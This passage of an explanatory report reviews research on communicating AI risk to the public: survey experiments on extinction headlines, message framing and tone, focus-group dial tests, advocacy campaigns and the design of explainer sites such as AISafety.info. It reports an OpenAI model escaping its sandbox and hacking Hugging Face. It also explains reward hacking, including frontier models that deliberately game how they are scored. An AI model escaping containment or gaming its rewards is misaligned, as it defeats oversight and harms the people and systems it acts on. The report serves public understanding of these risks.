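The headlines made people rate AI as more likely to cause existential harm, or to be capable of it. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the range. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The study's main finding was that worry about more immediate harms did not consistently fall.

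Five headlines are much less exposure than an hour with Soares, so a small effect is unsurprising. The design avoids the problem of asking people twice, but it doesn't remove demand effects, because seeing five items in a row about the end of humanity makes the expected answer easy to guess. Even so, this is the best evidence that exposure itself can raise perceived risk.

Experts are harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics, and randomly assigned each a short text to read. Three texts were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a WIRED article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued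 past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

Field suspects that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and the sample included AI safety researchers. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the readings should have had a clearer effect, although a text that takes less than five minutes to read may be too short to test this.

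### How long a change lasts

The Observatory, Wilson, AI Impacts, Field, and Kestin and Soares all measured people's reactions immediately. Based on earlier research, the Observatory believes about half of such an effect tends to last, which would reduce its 6.8-point rise to about 3.4 points.

Persuasion can have lasting effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later, even though some participants had held their beliefs very firmly.

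This is encouraging for educators, but the conversations had two advantages over an article or a video. The chatbot could respond to each person's own reasons, and for most conspiracy theories the evidence is heavily on one side. A video about extinction gives everyone the same argument about a future event that experts dispute. An effect that lasts two months is therefore closer to the best case for an AI safety video than to the likely one.

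Repeating a message may help its effect last. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* tested an inoculation message about climate change by exposing people to misinformation immediately, about ten days or about thirty days after they received it. The researchers expected the protection to last ten days but not thirty, unless people read the message again in between, and they conclude that boosters which strengthen memory make it last longer. Showing people a message about AI risk once is probably a poor way to keep them worried for long. In the autumn of 2026, however, the news reminded people of AI risk almost every week, at no cost to campaigners.

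### From belief to policy support

People who accept that AI is dangerous can still oppose regulating it, perhaps because they think regulation would fail. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, based on a master's dissertation at Oxford, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans in which messages about existential risk raised support for regulation above the level in a control group, whether their tone was fearful, hopeful or mixed. Fear helped, but persuading people that regulation would be effective seemed to matter even more. Explaining the danger may therefore win more support for a law if the explanation also covers why the law would work.

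Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policy and invited some to sign a petition, but their article's main text doesn't report the results. The best evidence about the gap between belief and policy support comes from climate change. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers gave climate sceptics either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or an unrelated article, and analysed 935 responses. The climate articles raised belief in the urgency of the problem by 0.23 standard deviations, but an index that gave equal weight to belief, policy support, action and donations rose by only 0.07. If the index is a simple average, the other three measures rose by an average of only about 0.02.

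*The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* also reports that information about the scientific consensus changed beliefs in the short run but did not make people more likely to think policy action was warranted or to give money.

People may be harder to persuade about climate change than about AI. Americans have had decades to take sides on climate change, and sceptics in particular have reasons to resist a policy even after an article has weakened their doubts. Large majorities already support AI regulation, so an educator often needs only to strengthen an existing preference. But this also means there are few people left to win over.

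There is reasonably firm evidence that explaining AI risk slightly raises the average person's estimate of it, at least for a few minutes. In the first section's made-up campaign, 10% of people who understood a video changed a belief. That assumption is plausible for an immediate reaction, since the share of people who became more worried, minus the share who became less worried, was 5% in the AI Impacts poll and 26% at Harvard. The evidence that changing beliefs increases policy support is much weaker. The Oxford experiment suggests that a message about AI can increase support for regulation, but the climate studies suggest that people who change their minds about a danger may not change their minds about what to do.

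## Which risks and which tone win support?

When Americans compare messages about AI side by side, they find those about jobs and children the most compelling and those about extinction the least. But people who read about extinction still become more worried, and more willing to regulate AI, than people who read nothing.

AI safety educators disagree about framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to emphasise. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should lead with jobs, children and relationships, because three years of warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement. The researchers come from the Seismic Foundation, the campaigning agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. These organisations work on mobilising the public, so they have a stake in the idea that the right message can mobilise people.

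MIRI and ControlAI prefer to speak plainly about extinction. They think people can't demand protection from a danger nobody has told them about, and that anyone who believes in the danger should say so. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder new to the field, mostly sides with Trippenbach and colleagues, but praises ControlAI's three-person team for winning over more than a hundred parliamentarians by talking about catastrophe. It objects to using the same message on the public.

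Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect extinction to be a poor message. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They find it hard to engage with anything they can't connect to their own lives. The researchers admit that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

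They also raise a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion even though its subject was mass death. They answer that schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people still remembered the Second World War. This answer is reasonable, but it relies entirely on the third reason. The film shows that a message can succeed even if it reminds people of death, and a real accident with AI might make extinction easier to imagine.

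### A contest between eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages addressed each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

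The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Unlike with a rating scale, people couldn't rate every message highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in all (1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages per question / 18 messages). A score of zero means people picked a message as most compelling about as often as they picked it as least compelling.

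Messages about jobs did best, followed by the three about children, which all did similarly well. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, while people more often rejected the messages about inequality and mental health. Existential risk came last overall. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of the study, exaggerates in calling it the lowest-performing theme across all demographics. In the detailed results, it ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

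The ranking is relative because every question has one winner and one loser. Some theme had to finish below zero even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act. Without a group that saw no messages, the test also can't show whether the extinction messages did any good or harm. People also don't always correctly predict what would get them to write a letter.

A bigger weakness is that only three messages represent each theme. One mental health message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. A better message about extinction might also have raised that theme's score. The thousands of choices make each message's score precise, but they don't make three messages more representative of what could be said about a theme.

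The researchers conclude that people respond to concrete, present dangers, but their results fit "concrete" better than "present". Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did better than messages about inequality and mental health, which are problems people already have. The weapons messages did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. (The test ran just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack.) Campaigners who want to talk about catastrophe could therefore try talking about a specific weapon before giving up on the subject.

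### The two audiences

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend two audiences, which they found in a separate survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The survey took place in June 2025 and contained 15 questions that asked people to place themselves between two opposite statements. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together into a smaller number of scales, and a statistical model then sorted the respondents into 20 groups with similar views. Five groups combined worry about AI, or about their own jobs, with a habit of taking civic action. Two of these looked especially promising:

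- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, about 20 million people across the five countries, are educated, use AI a lot, and join protests much more often than average. Most have mid-level office jobs, and they are twice as likely as others to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
- **World Guardians**, about 31 million people, are somewhat older, richer and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and they worry more about society and future generations than about their own jobs. Some 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

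The 18 messages were shown to a different sample, so the advice to approach these groups with everyday harms rests on what they say worries them. That advice may not suit the World Guardians, who already care about climate change and about AI making decisions in war, and might well listen to an argument about humanity's future.

### Which everyday harm?

Research on everyday harms doesn't agree on which one works best. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal for the project, it had planned to assign people at random to messages about different harms and to measure both what they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the results as an index of willingness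 to act:

| Harm people read about | Score |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index compares each harm with the best performer, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. Extinction did badly again, this time in another country and with random assignment, which makes the American result more believable. But the environment was not among the six American themes. What people worry about most is evidently a poor guide to what they will act on, because relationships did much worse than a campaigner would expect from opinion polls. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, slightly more people worried about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%).

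The forum post suggests that children may be the exception, since the trial's relationships category did not single them out. It also compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered over 1,800 signatures. The comparison proves little, because signing a petition is much easier than attending a protest.

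Other researchers have tried frames that don't fit either side of the dispute. *UK Compass*, a study of British voters, found that presenting regulation as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires was the only frame that appealed to both Green supporters on the left and Reform supporters on the right. Even most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative.

How a message presents a risk may also matter. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with short stories, drafted with ChatGPT and edited for consistency. Vivid stories seemed to convey the risks better, particularly when they focused on a person. But the failed message about the AI therapist was also a personal story, and in the American test, messages about jobs and children worked better when they stated the risk than when they told a vivid story or cited what other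 people think. A story probably helps when readers can see themselves in it, but the two studies are too different to confirm this.

Companies can also choose how to frame AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed messages about AI's effect on the environment to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies. So the environment may be a strong theme for campaigners, but their opponents can use it too.

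### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some researchers and journalists also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that this suits the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi designed their three experiments to test this "distraction hypothesis" and registered their predictions in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

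Besides the headlines about existential risk, Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about immediate risks and another group headlines about AI's benefits. They then asked whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. If the hypothesis were right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. Each of these measures appeared in two of the experiments:

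| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the last experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six figures, the drop of 0.42, suggests distraction. It was of borderline statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger final experiment. The increases are also weak evidence, since only the first, +0.18, remained significant after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so a few odd results are to be expected. In the final experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

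This is good evidence that a reader's worry about extinction doesn't replace worry about jobs or misinformation. But governments and funders have to divide limited time and money among these risks, while survey respondents can say they are very worried about all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

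*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument step by step and finds it weak in several places. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment boom and the fear of extinction, in which case the fear did not cause the boom. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible if a message is very abstract, deals only with systems that don't exist yet, and openly plays down current harms. Educators can easily avoid all three of these features in their own messages.

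### Fear, hope and a mixture

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* tested tone rather than subject. Johanna, an Oxford master's student, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, and three of the groups read one article each. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because they get out of control. The fearful article dealt only with the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope.

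| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| How large people thought the risk was | Fear raised it most, then the mixture, then hope |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it; hope had the highest average, but the articles did not differ significantly from one another |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fear raised it most |
| Intention to read more about the risks and talk about them | Fear and hope both raised it a little |

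On the seven-point scale of risk, 9% of those who read the fearful article chose the highest answer, compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people per group, that is roughly 27 people compared with 6. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest answer. This is evidence against the idea that reminders of death simply make people defensive, because the fearful article should then have done worst.

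However, readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which limited its effect on their view of the risk. The hopeful article apparently made up for its weaker warning by being more believable and by persuading people that regulation would work. An automatic summary posted under the study claims that hope creates greater support for regulation, but the statistics don't justify that. Hopeful feelings reduced support for a pause, which makes sense because someone who has just read that experts are making progress has less reason to want one.

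A campaigner who wants a new agency can therefore choose any of the three tones, and one who wants a pause should probably choose fear. Neither conclusion is very secure, because each tone had only one article and, as a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out, the articles may have differed in more than tone. The study also didn't assign people their emotions, so its analysis of how fear or credibility produced the effects is less reliable than its comparison between groups. Johanna asks readers to be cautious because this was her first study of the kind and she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

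### A real incident

By the summer of 2026, campaigners could cite an incident that their earlier messages lacked, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, one in July and one in August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

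In the first round, the script said participants should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of what had happened at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. They stopped treating talk of future risks as fearmongering and began to bring up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

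Engagious found that one order worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved to the Hugging Face incident, then described catastrophic risks, and ended with specific policies. Engagious had expected that discussing present harms would earn enough trust to introduce catastrophic ones, but found that people needed a real example in between. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' reasoning about *The Day After*, but undermines their advice to keep extinction out of public campaigns. They tested their messages nine months before the incident, and messages about extinction might not do as badly today.

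Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no scores for the two scripts. The second script also admitted that the risks sounded like Hollywood, which may have disarmed people, and it dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which participants who used AI didn't believe of themselves. The improvement therefore doesn't show what effect the Hugging Face story would have on its own, but a campaigner can copy the whole script.

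### "Protect What's Human"

The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", uses everyday framing in television advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine, a North Carolina news site, reports that $1.2 million of the $8 million budget was for television, streaming and online advertisements in that state, or about 11 cents per resident.

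The two advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show carpenters cutting wood, farmers running their hands over wheat, and children reading and riding bikes. Their message is that tools have always made people faster and stronger without replacing them. Hardin quotes text saying that no machine can feel proud of its labour or give a child a conscience. Hardin's announcement also quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, but nobody in it mentions extinction.

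Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, told Cardinal & Pine that the human race as a whole was also at risk, and that there were only a year or two left to get a handle on the problem. He wants outside experts to test AI systems before release, as regulators do with new drugs. The campaign thus starts with risks to work and family and ends with a policy that could also reduce larger risks.

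Nobody can judge the campaign's effect from either account. Hardin's announcement sets no target, such as a rise in support for a bill, and Cardinal & Pine's article appeared only a month after the advertisements did. The national polls are little help, because most Americans lived outside the five states. The institute began where several legislatures were considering AI laws, and people there were probably hearing more about AI anyway. It could instead have picked its first states at random from a list of suitable ones and later compared opinion there with opinion in the other states on the list. Comparing the five states with similar ones, using polls from before and after February, would still be informative.

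### Would a law about jobs prevent a catastrophe?

The main objection to framing AI risk around everyday concerns is that the resulting laws may address only those concerns. A government that wants to calm fears about jobs will probably think first of retraining or unemployment pay, and neither makes a powerful AI system easier to control. A government worried about children can set an age limit for chatbots and stop there. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that shallow measures might pacify the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with AI, and that the industry could portray the whole campaign as a moral panic.

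They reply that some remedies for everyday harms also help against larger ones. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, lawmakers might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator that has learnt to enforce such rules for chatbots has staff and powers it could use on more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda. Something similar may be starting with AI, where IPPR, a British think tank, sees a growing coalition that includes people protesting about extreme risks, copyright and children's safety.

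The reply works much better for children than for jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues base their list of useful laws on chatbot suicides and offer no such list for employment. One would be hard to write, since even a perfectly safe and obedient AI system can take someone's job. Another problem is that people in their focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk with politics. Job loss, the theme that won the message test, therefore has the weakest link to laws meant to prevent catastrophe.

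Even a law on testing may miss serious risks. Testing whether a chatbot encourages suicide doesn't show whether the same model would help someone build a weapon. And a rule that applies when a product goes on sale doesn't cover a system that is dangerous while the company is still testing it, like the one that hacked Hugging Face.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers a British precedent. After Molly Russell's father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her before her death, the debate moved from bad content to platform design. The Online Safety Act that followed was far broader than the original case, and ministers keep adding to it. But the Act expanded to cover more kinds of online harm, which is a smaller step than moving from chatbots to loss of control. The post calls the overlap with laws on the most powerful systems its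 least proven claim.

A more direct way around the objection is to open with an everyday harm and then ask for a law that covers catastrophic ones. Participants in the first round of focus groups supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents, a "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports. Conservatives who disliked "more regulation" in general were more receptive to these specific measures. The AI Policy Institute paired most of its policy options with the strongest objection to them, and it likewise reports that support for oversight persists across different framings of the question. If so, the opening message matters for getting people's attention but need not decide which law they will support.

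Lawmakers change bills before they pass them, though. A parent who joined a campaign because of chatbots may be satisfied with a version that keeps the age limit and drops the kill switch. To fight for the kill switch, that parent has to know what it is for. This is a good reason for a campaign about everyday harms to explain catastrophic risk at some point. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that doing so won't make people care less about the harm that brought them in.

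## How should an explanatory website or blog be made?

A campaign that opens with concerns about jobs or children needs somewhere to send people who want the rest of the argument, usually a website. Starting one is fairly cheap, but the history of AISafety.info shows that it is harder to keep several hundred pages correct and to find funding for that work.

### Linked questions instead of one long page

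Rob Miles started AISafety.info as an interactive list of questions and answers about existential risk. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, its February 2023 call for writers, says that most such lists are either so long that readers can't find their question or so short that they don't answer it. So AISafety.info showed a few questions at first, and clicking on one opened its answer and brought up related questions. Readers could also search by meaning rather than exact wording, and ask the editors for missing answers.

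AISafety.info had 280 answers by October 2023, when its team invited comments in *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*. One commenter read the opening's statement that AI systems had become increasingly capable as a beginner would, and asked, "Capable of what?" Another found that opened answers piled up on the screen with no easy way to close them. An outsider sorted the answers by topic in *aisafety.info, the Table of Content* to help people who wanted to browse more freely.

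Linked questions work well for readers who arrive with a question, but many beginners don't know enough to have one. The AISafety.info team later wrote two introductions for busy lay readers and asked for criticism of them in its *Community Feedback Request*. One is a 16-minute article, and the other is a series of 14 articles that take three to five minutes each, or about an hour in all. By March 2026, the site had moved some way from a list of questions towards an essay. Its front page, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, opened with a warning about extinction and linked to four short arguments, with the chatbot further down.

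AISafety.info aims to inform people rather than to promote a policy. Its page *What is this site about?* limits the site's scope to dangers on the scale of human extinction, from future systems that act in ways nobody intended. A parent who arrives after seeing an advertisement about chatbots and children would find that the site is mostly about something else. A campaign that opens with everyday harms needs at least one page of its own to connect them to extinction-scale dangers.

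### Who writes the answers, and who pays

AISafety.info described its writing process in a guide for a weekend event in June 2023. A writer picks a question, claims its shared document and drafts a few paragraphs with links. Other contributors comment on the draft. Once the writer is confident in it, a reviewer reads it before it is published. Writers at the event could use a language model for a first draft if they labeled it, took responsibility for any invented facts and knew the subject well enough to spot them.

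Some of the questions came from beginners, through AISafety.info's monthly forum thread for questions people might be embarrassed to ask. Readers can suggest corrections to an answer by clicking an edit button, which opens the underlying document for comments. At the soft launch, the team listed factual and logical errors first among the feedback it wanted.

Volunteers built AISafety.info's software in their free time, but some of the writing was paid. Up to five fellows earned $2,500 a month for three months, so each round cost at most $37,500. In a 2023 funding application, the project reported about $100,000 in grants for writers and an offer of another $75,000. If all $100,000 had gone into the roughly 300 answers then online, each would have cost about $330, which is not much for a page that may be useful for years.

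AISafety.info has since run short of money. *Keep Stampy Alive*, a funding appeal named after the site's chatbot, says the project is "about to die". The project normally spends about $12,000 a month and had cut this to $6,000 with a skeleton crew. As of May 2026, the appeal had raised $395 of its $40,000 goal, enough for about two days at the lower rate.

AISafety.info was still online in March 2026 and was asking readers to fill in a survey. Alignment Research Feed, which lists new writing on AI safety, includes the site's February 26, 2026, answer to "What is a representation theorem?" The question concerns the mathematics of preferences, and few lay readers will ask it. A project that depends on volunteers may end up answering the questions they enjoy writing about rather than the ones lay readers ask.

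AISafety.info had 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days in 2023, before its soft launch. Steven Kaas, who led the writers, thought the figure was a weak guide to longer-term traffic, and it is a weaker guide still to readership in 2026.

### A chatbot with a library

AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that Stampy gives a human-written answer when the site has one. Otherwise it generates an answer in three steps:

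1. A search program looks through a chosen library of AI safety articles and blog posts for passages relevant to the question.
2. A language model receives those passages, with an instruction to summarise them.
3. The reader sees the summary with links to the sources.

This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model rely less on what it learned in training and lets readers check the answer. Stampy can still make things up, and its front page carries a warning to always verify its sources. The warning is honest, but beginners are the least able to judge whether a research paper supports a summary of it.

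AISafety.info's *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* describes the patterns a team member saw in recordings of visits to the chatbot from June to early August 2024. Many visits were very brief. Some visitors chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer. Fewer asked a second question, which was almost always another suggested one. The team member thought the chatbot handled sincere questions from outsiders well enough, though it sometimes failed to respond. Visitors who typed their own question could also get a generated answer when the site already had a human-written one.

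These are informal notes on an early version, but they suggest that a small team should write good answers to a few dozen questions that the site offers visitors before it builds a chatbot. Most visitors would find the answers they wanted, and someone would have checked every word.

### What other kinds of site let a reader do

A long essay lets a reader follow one argument, in one voice, from beginning to end. Urban's 2015 essays did this for people who had never thought about superintelligence and so had no questions to look up. But a reader who gets stuck on one objection has no separate page to turn to for an answer. Corrections are also easy to miss. Muehlhauser published his corrections to Urban's essays separately, so anyone who read only the essays would not have seen them.

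A regularly updated blog or research site lets readers keep up with a subject that changes every month. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, put out 40 issues of its newsletter in 2025, ten times as many as the year before, according to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025* (2025). But new readers have missed the earlier posts, so a blog for lay readers also needs a permanent starting page that someone keeps up to date.

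AI 2027, a website published in April 2025, tells a detailed story about how AI might develop. It credits the blogger Scott Alexander with rewriting the researchers' text in an engaging style and thanks hundreds of people for reviewing it. The site also includes the forecasting research behind the story and an alternate branch by another writer, David Abecassis. Readers can more easily imagine how one step could lead to the next from a story than from a list of questions.

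The site has had far more readers than AISafety.info. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that designed it, counted more than nine million views by December 2025 and claims about 30% of the credit for its impact. The 30% figure comes from an appeal for donations, which is a reason to treat it with some caution. But other teams asked Lightcone for similar websites, which suggests they also thought the design mattered.

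But page views don't show how much people read. Similarweb (2025), a company that estimates web traffic, put the average visit to AI 2027 in October 2025 at 2 minutes 45 seconds. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 700 words, a small part of the scenario. About half of visits ended after a single page. The average may combine a few people who read everything with many who left at once, and the site was six months old by then, so earlier visitors may have behaved differently. Still, a scenario's writers should put what they most want people to know near the top.

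### Reward hacking, first for specialists and then for everyone else

Reward hacking is a good test of an explanation because specialists have an exact definition of it and a lay reader can grasp the idea in a minute. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system's actions earn a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Developers usually can't reward exactly what they want, so they reward something they can measure, called a proxy.

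Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition. Let π stand for a policy, meaning a complete way of behaving. Let J(π) be the total reward the policy earns on average under the true reward function, which measures what the developers want, and let J′(π) be its average total under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which

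J′(π₂) > J′(π₁) and J(π₂) < J(π₁).

Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is hackable if there is a pair of policies for which switching from the first to the second improves the measured result but makes the real one worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

AISafety.info's *What is reward hacking?* gives a real example from 2016, when OpenAI trained a system on *Coast Runners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for collecting items. The system learned to collect points indefinitely by going round in a circle, and it never finished the race. Suppose that finishing earns 1,000 points and circling earns 1,200 (both figures are invented), and that the developers value a finished race at 1 and an unfinished one at 0. Switching to circling raises the points, J′, from 1,000 to 1,200 but lowers the value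 to the developers, J, from 1 to 0, so the points are a hackable proxy.

AISafety.info's own definition is already simpler. It describes an agent that finds loopholes or shortcuts to maximise its reward without achieving the goal its developers envisioned. But it also uses "reinforcement learning agent" and "specification gaming", and a newcomer may stop there. A version for someone with no background could read:

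> Developers often train an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the system gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted, which is called reward hacking. In 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game that gave points for picking up items. The system learned to go round in circles collecting points, and never finished the race. It found this trick by trial and error, but some newer systems work out how they are being scored and deliberately look for a way around it. The boat did no harm, but a system used for real work could do damage while still getting an excellent score.

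Each change makes the text easier and gives something up:

| Specialist version | Lay version | What the reader gains | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Score | A familiar word | A game score only records how someone did, whereas a reward also changes the system; the first sentence has to explain this |
| True reward function | What the developers wanted | No mathematics | The hint that developers may not be able to state exactly what they want |
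| One average rises while the other falls | A high score without doing what they wanted | One short phrase | The comparison between two policies; a system can hack its reward and still do part of the job |
| Any policy and any proxy | A boat in a game | Something to picture | The generality; some readers will think the problem is confined to games |
| Nothing about consequences | A system with a real job could do damage | A reason to care | Some certainty, because this is a prediction |

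The definition needs to include both the high score and the failure to do the job. "Getting a high score in a way nobody intended" is too broad, because it would also cover a system that surprised and delighted its developers by finding a faster line around the course and winning the race.

The word "cheating" is harder to judge. It suggests that the system knew the rules and chose to break them, which is wrong for the boat. But *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and purposely do things their developers don't want to get a high reward. For those models, "cheating" is more accurate than "stumbling on a loophole", so the lay version describes the two cases separately. The word "hacking" also needs care, because in 2026 many readers will associate it with AI agents breaking into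 another company's computers.

A writer can check the explanation by asking a few readers whether new cases fit the idea. A cleaning robot that makes a mess to earn rewards for cleaning it up fits, but a chatbot that gets a date wrong because it never learned it doesn't. Someone who gets both right has understood the idea, even if they can't recite the definition.

### Does it matter whether an AI "thinks"?

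Critics fear that words such as "thinks", "decides" and "hallucinates" lead the public to overestimate AI systems. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether such language changes readers' opinions. Americans recruited through Prolific gave their views on AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

Four groups read about either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. The researchers prepared two versions for each subject that differed only in wording. One version of a passage stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms, which the researchers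 called the Doomsday packet. The researchers kept only the 815 of 900 people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control, and whether AI is good for society. They compared the groups using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the data are five times as likely if the language makes no difference as they would be if it had the kind of effect the researchers assumed. With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

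The study is decent evidence that describing AI in human terms has little immediate effect on opinion. The evidence is weaker on loss of human control, the question AI safety educators care about most, because the result for texts about language models alone was inconclusive. The study also can't show how years of reading that chatbots "think" might affect someone.

The Doomsday packet had a clearer effect. Its 97 readers thought worse of AI's impact on society afterwards, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37), but the questions on testing were different before and after, which may explain some of the change. The result for loss of control was again inconclusive, even though the articles were about catastrophe.

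Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, so this part of the study has the weaknesses of any pre-post study. They also report "strong evidence" that these readers used more human-like language about AI in their own writing afterwards. The Bayes factor for that is only 2.671, which is weak. (They describe a slightly larger one, 2.893, as weak when it points the other way.)

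Human-like language may make an explanation easier to understand. Among people who read about language models, 38 of 200 failed the comprehension test after reading the version without human-like language, compared with 25 of 200 after the version with it. The difference could be chance, and there was almost none for recommendation systems (ten failures and nine). But "how they think" is plausibly easier to follow than "the mechanisms behind them".

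An occasional "thinks" probably won't change people's opinions about AI, so writers can choose their words for accuracy and clarity. Accuracy still matters because the study measured opinions, and a reader can misunderstand how a system works without changing theirs. For example, "The boat wanted more points" is false, and a reader may conclude from it that the fix is to make the boat want something else. "The system learned to go round in circles" is true and just as easy to read.

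### Uncertainty and objections

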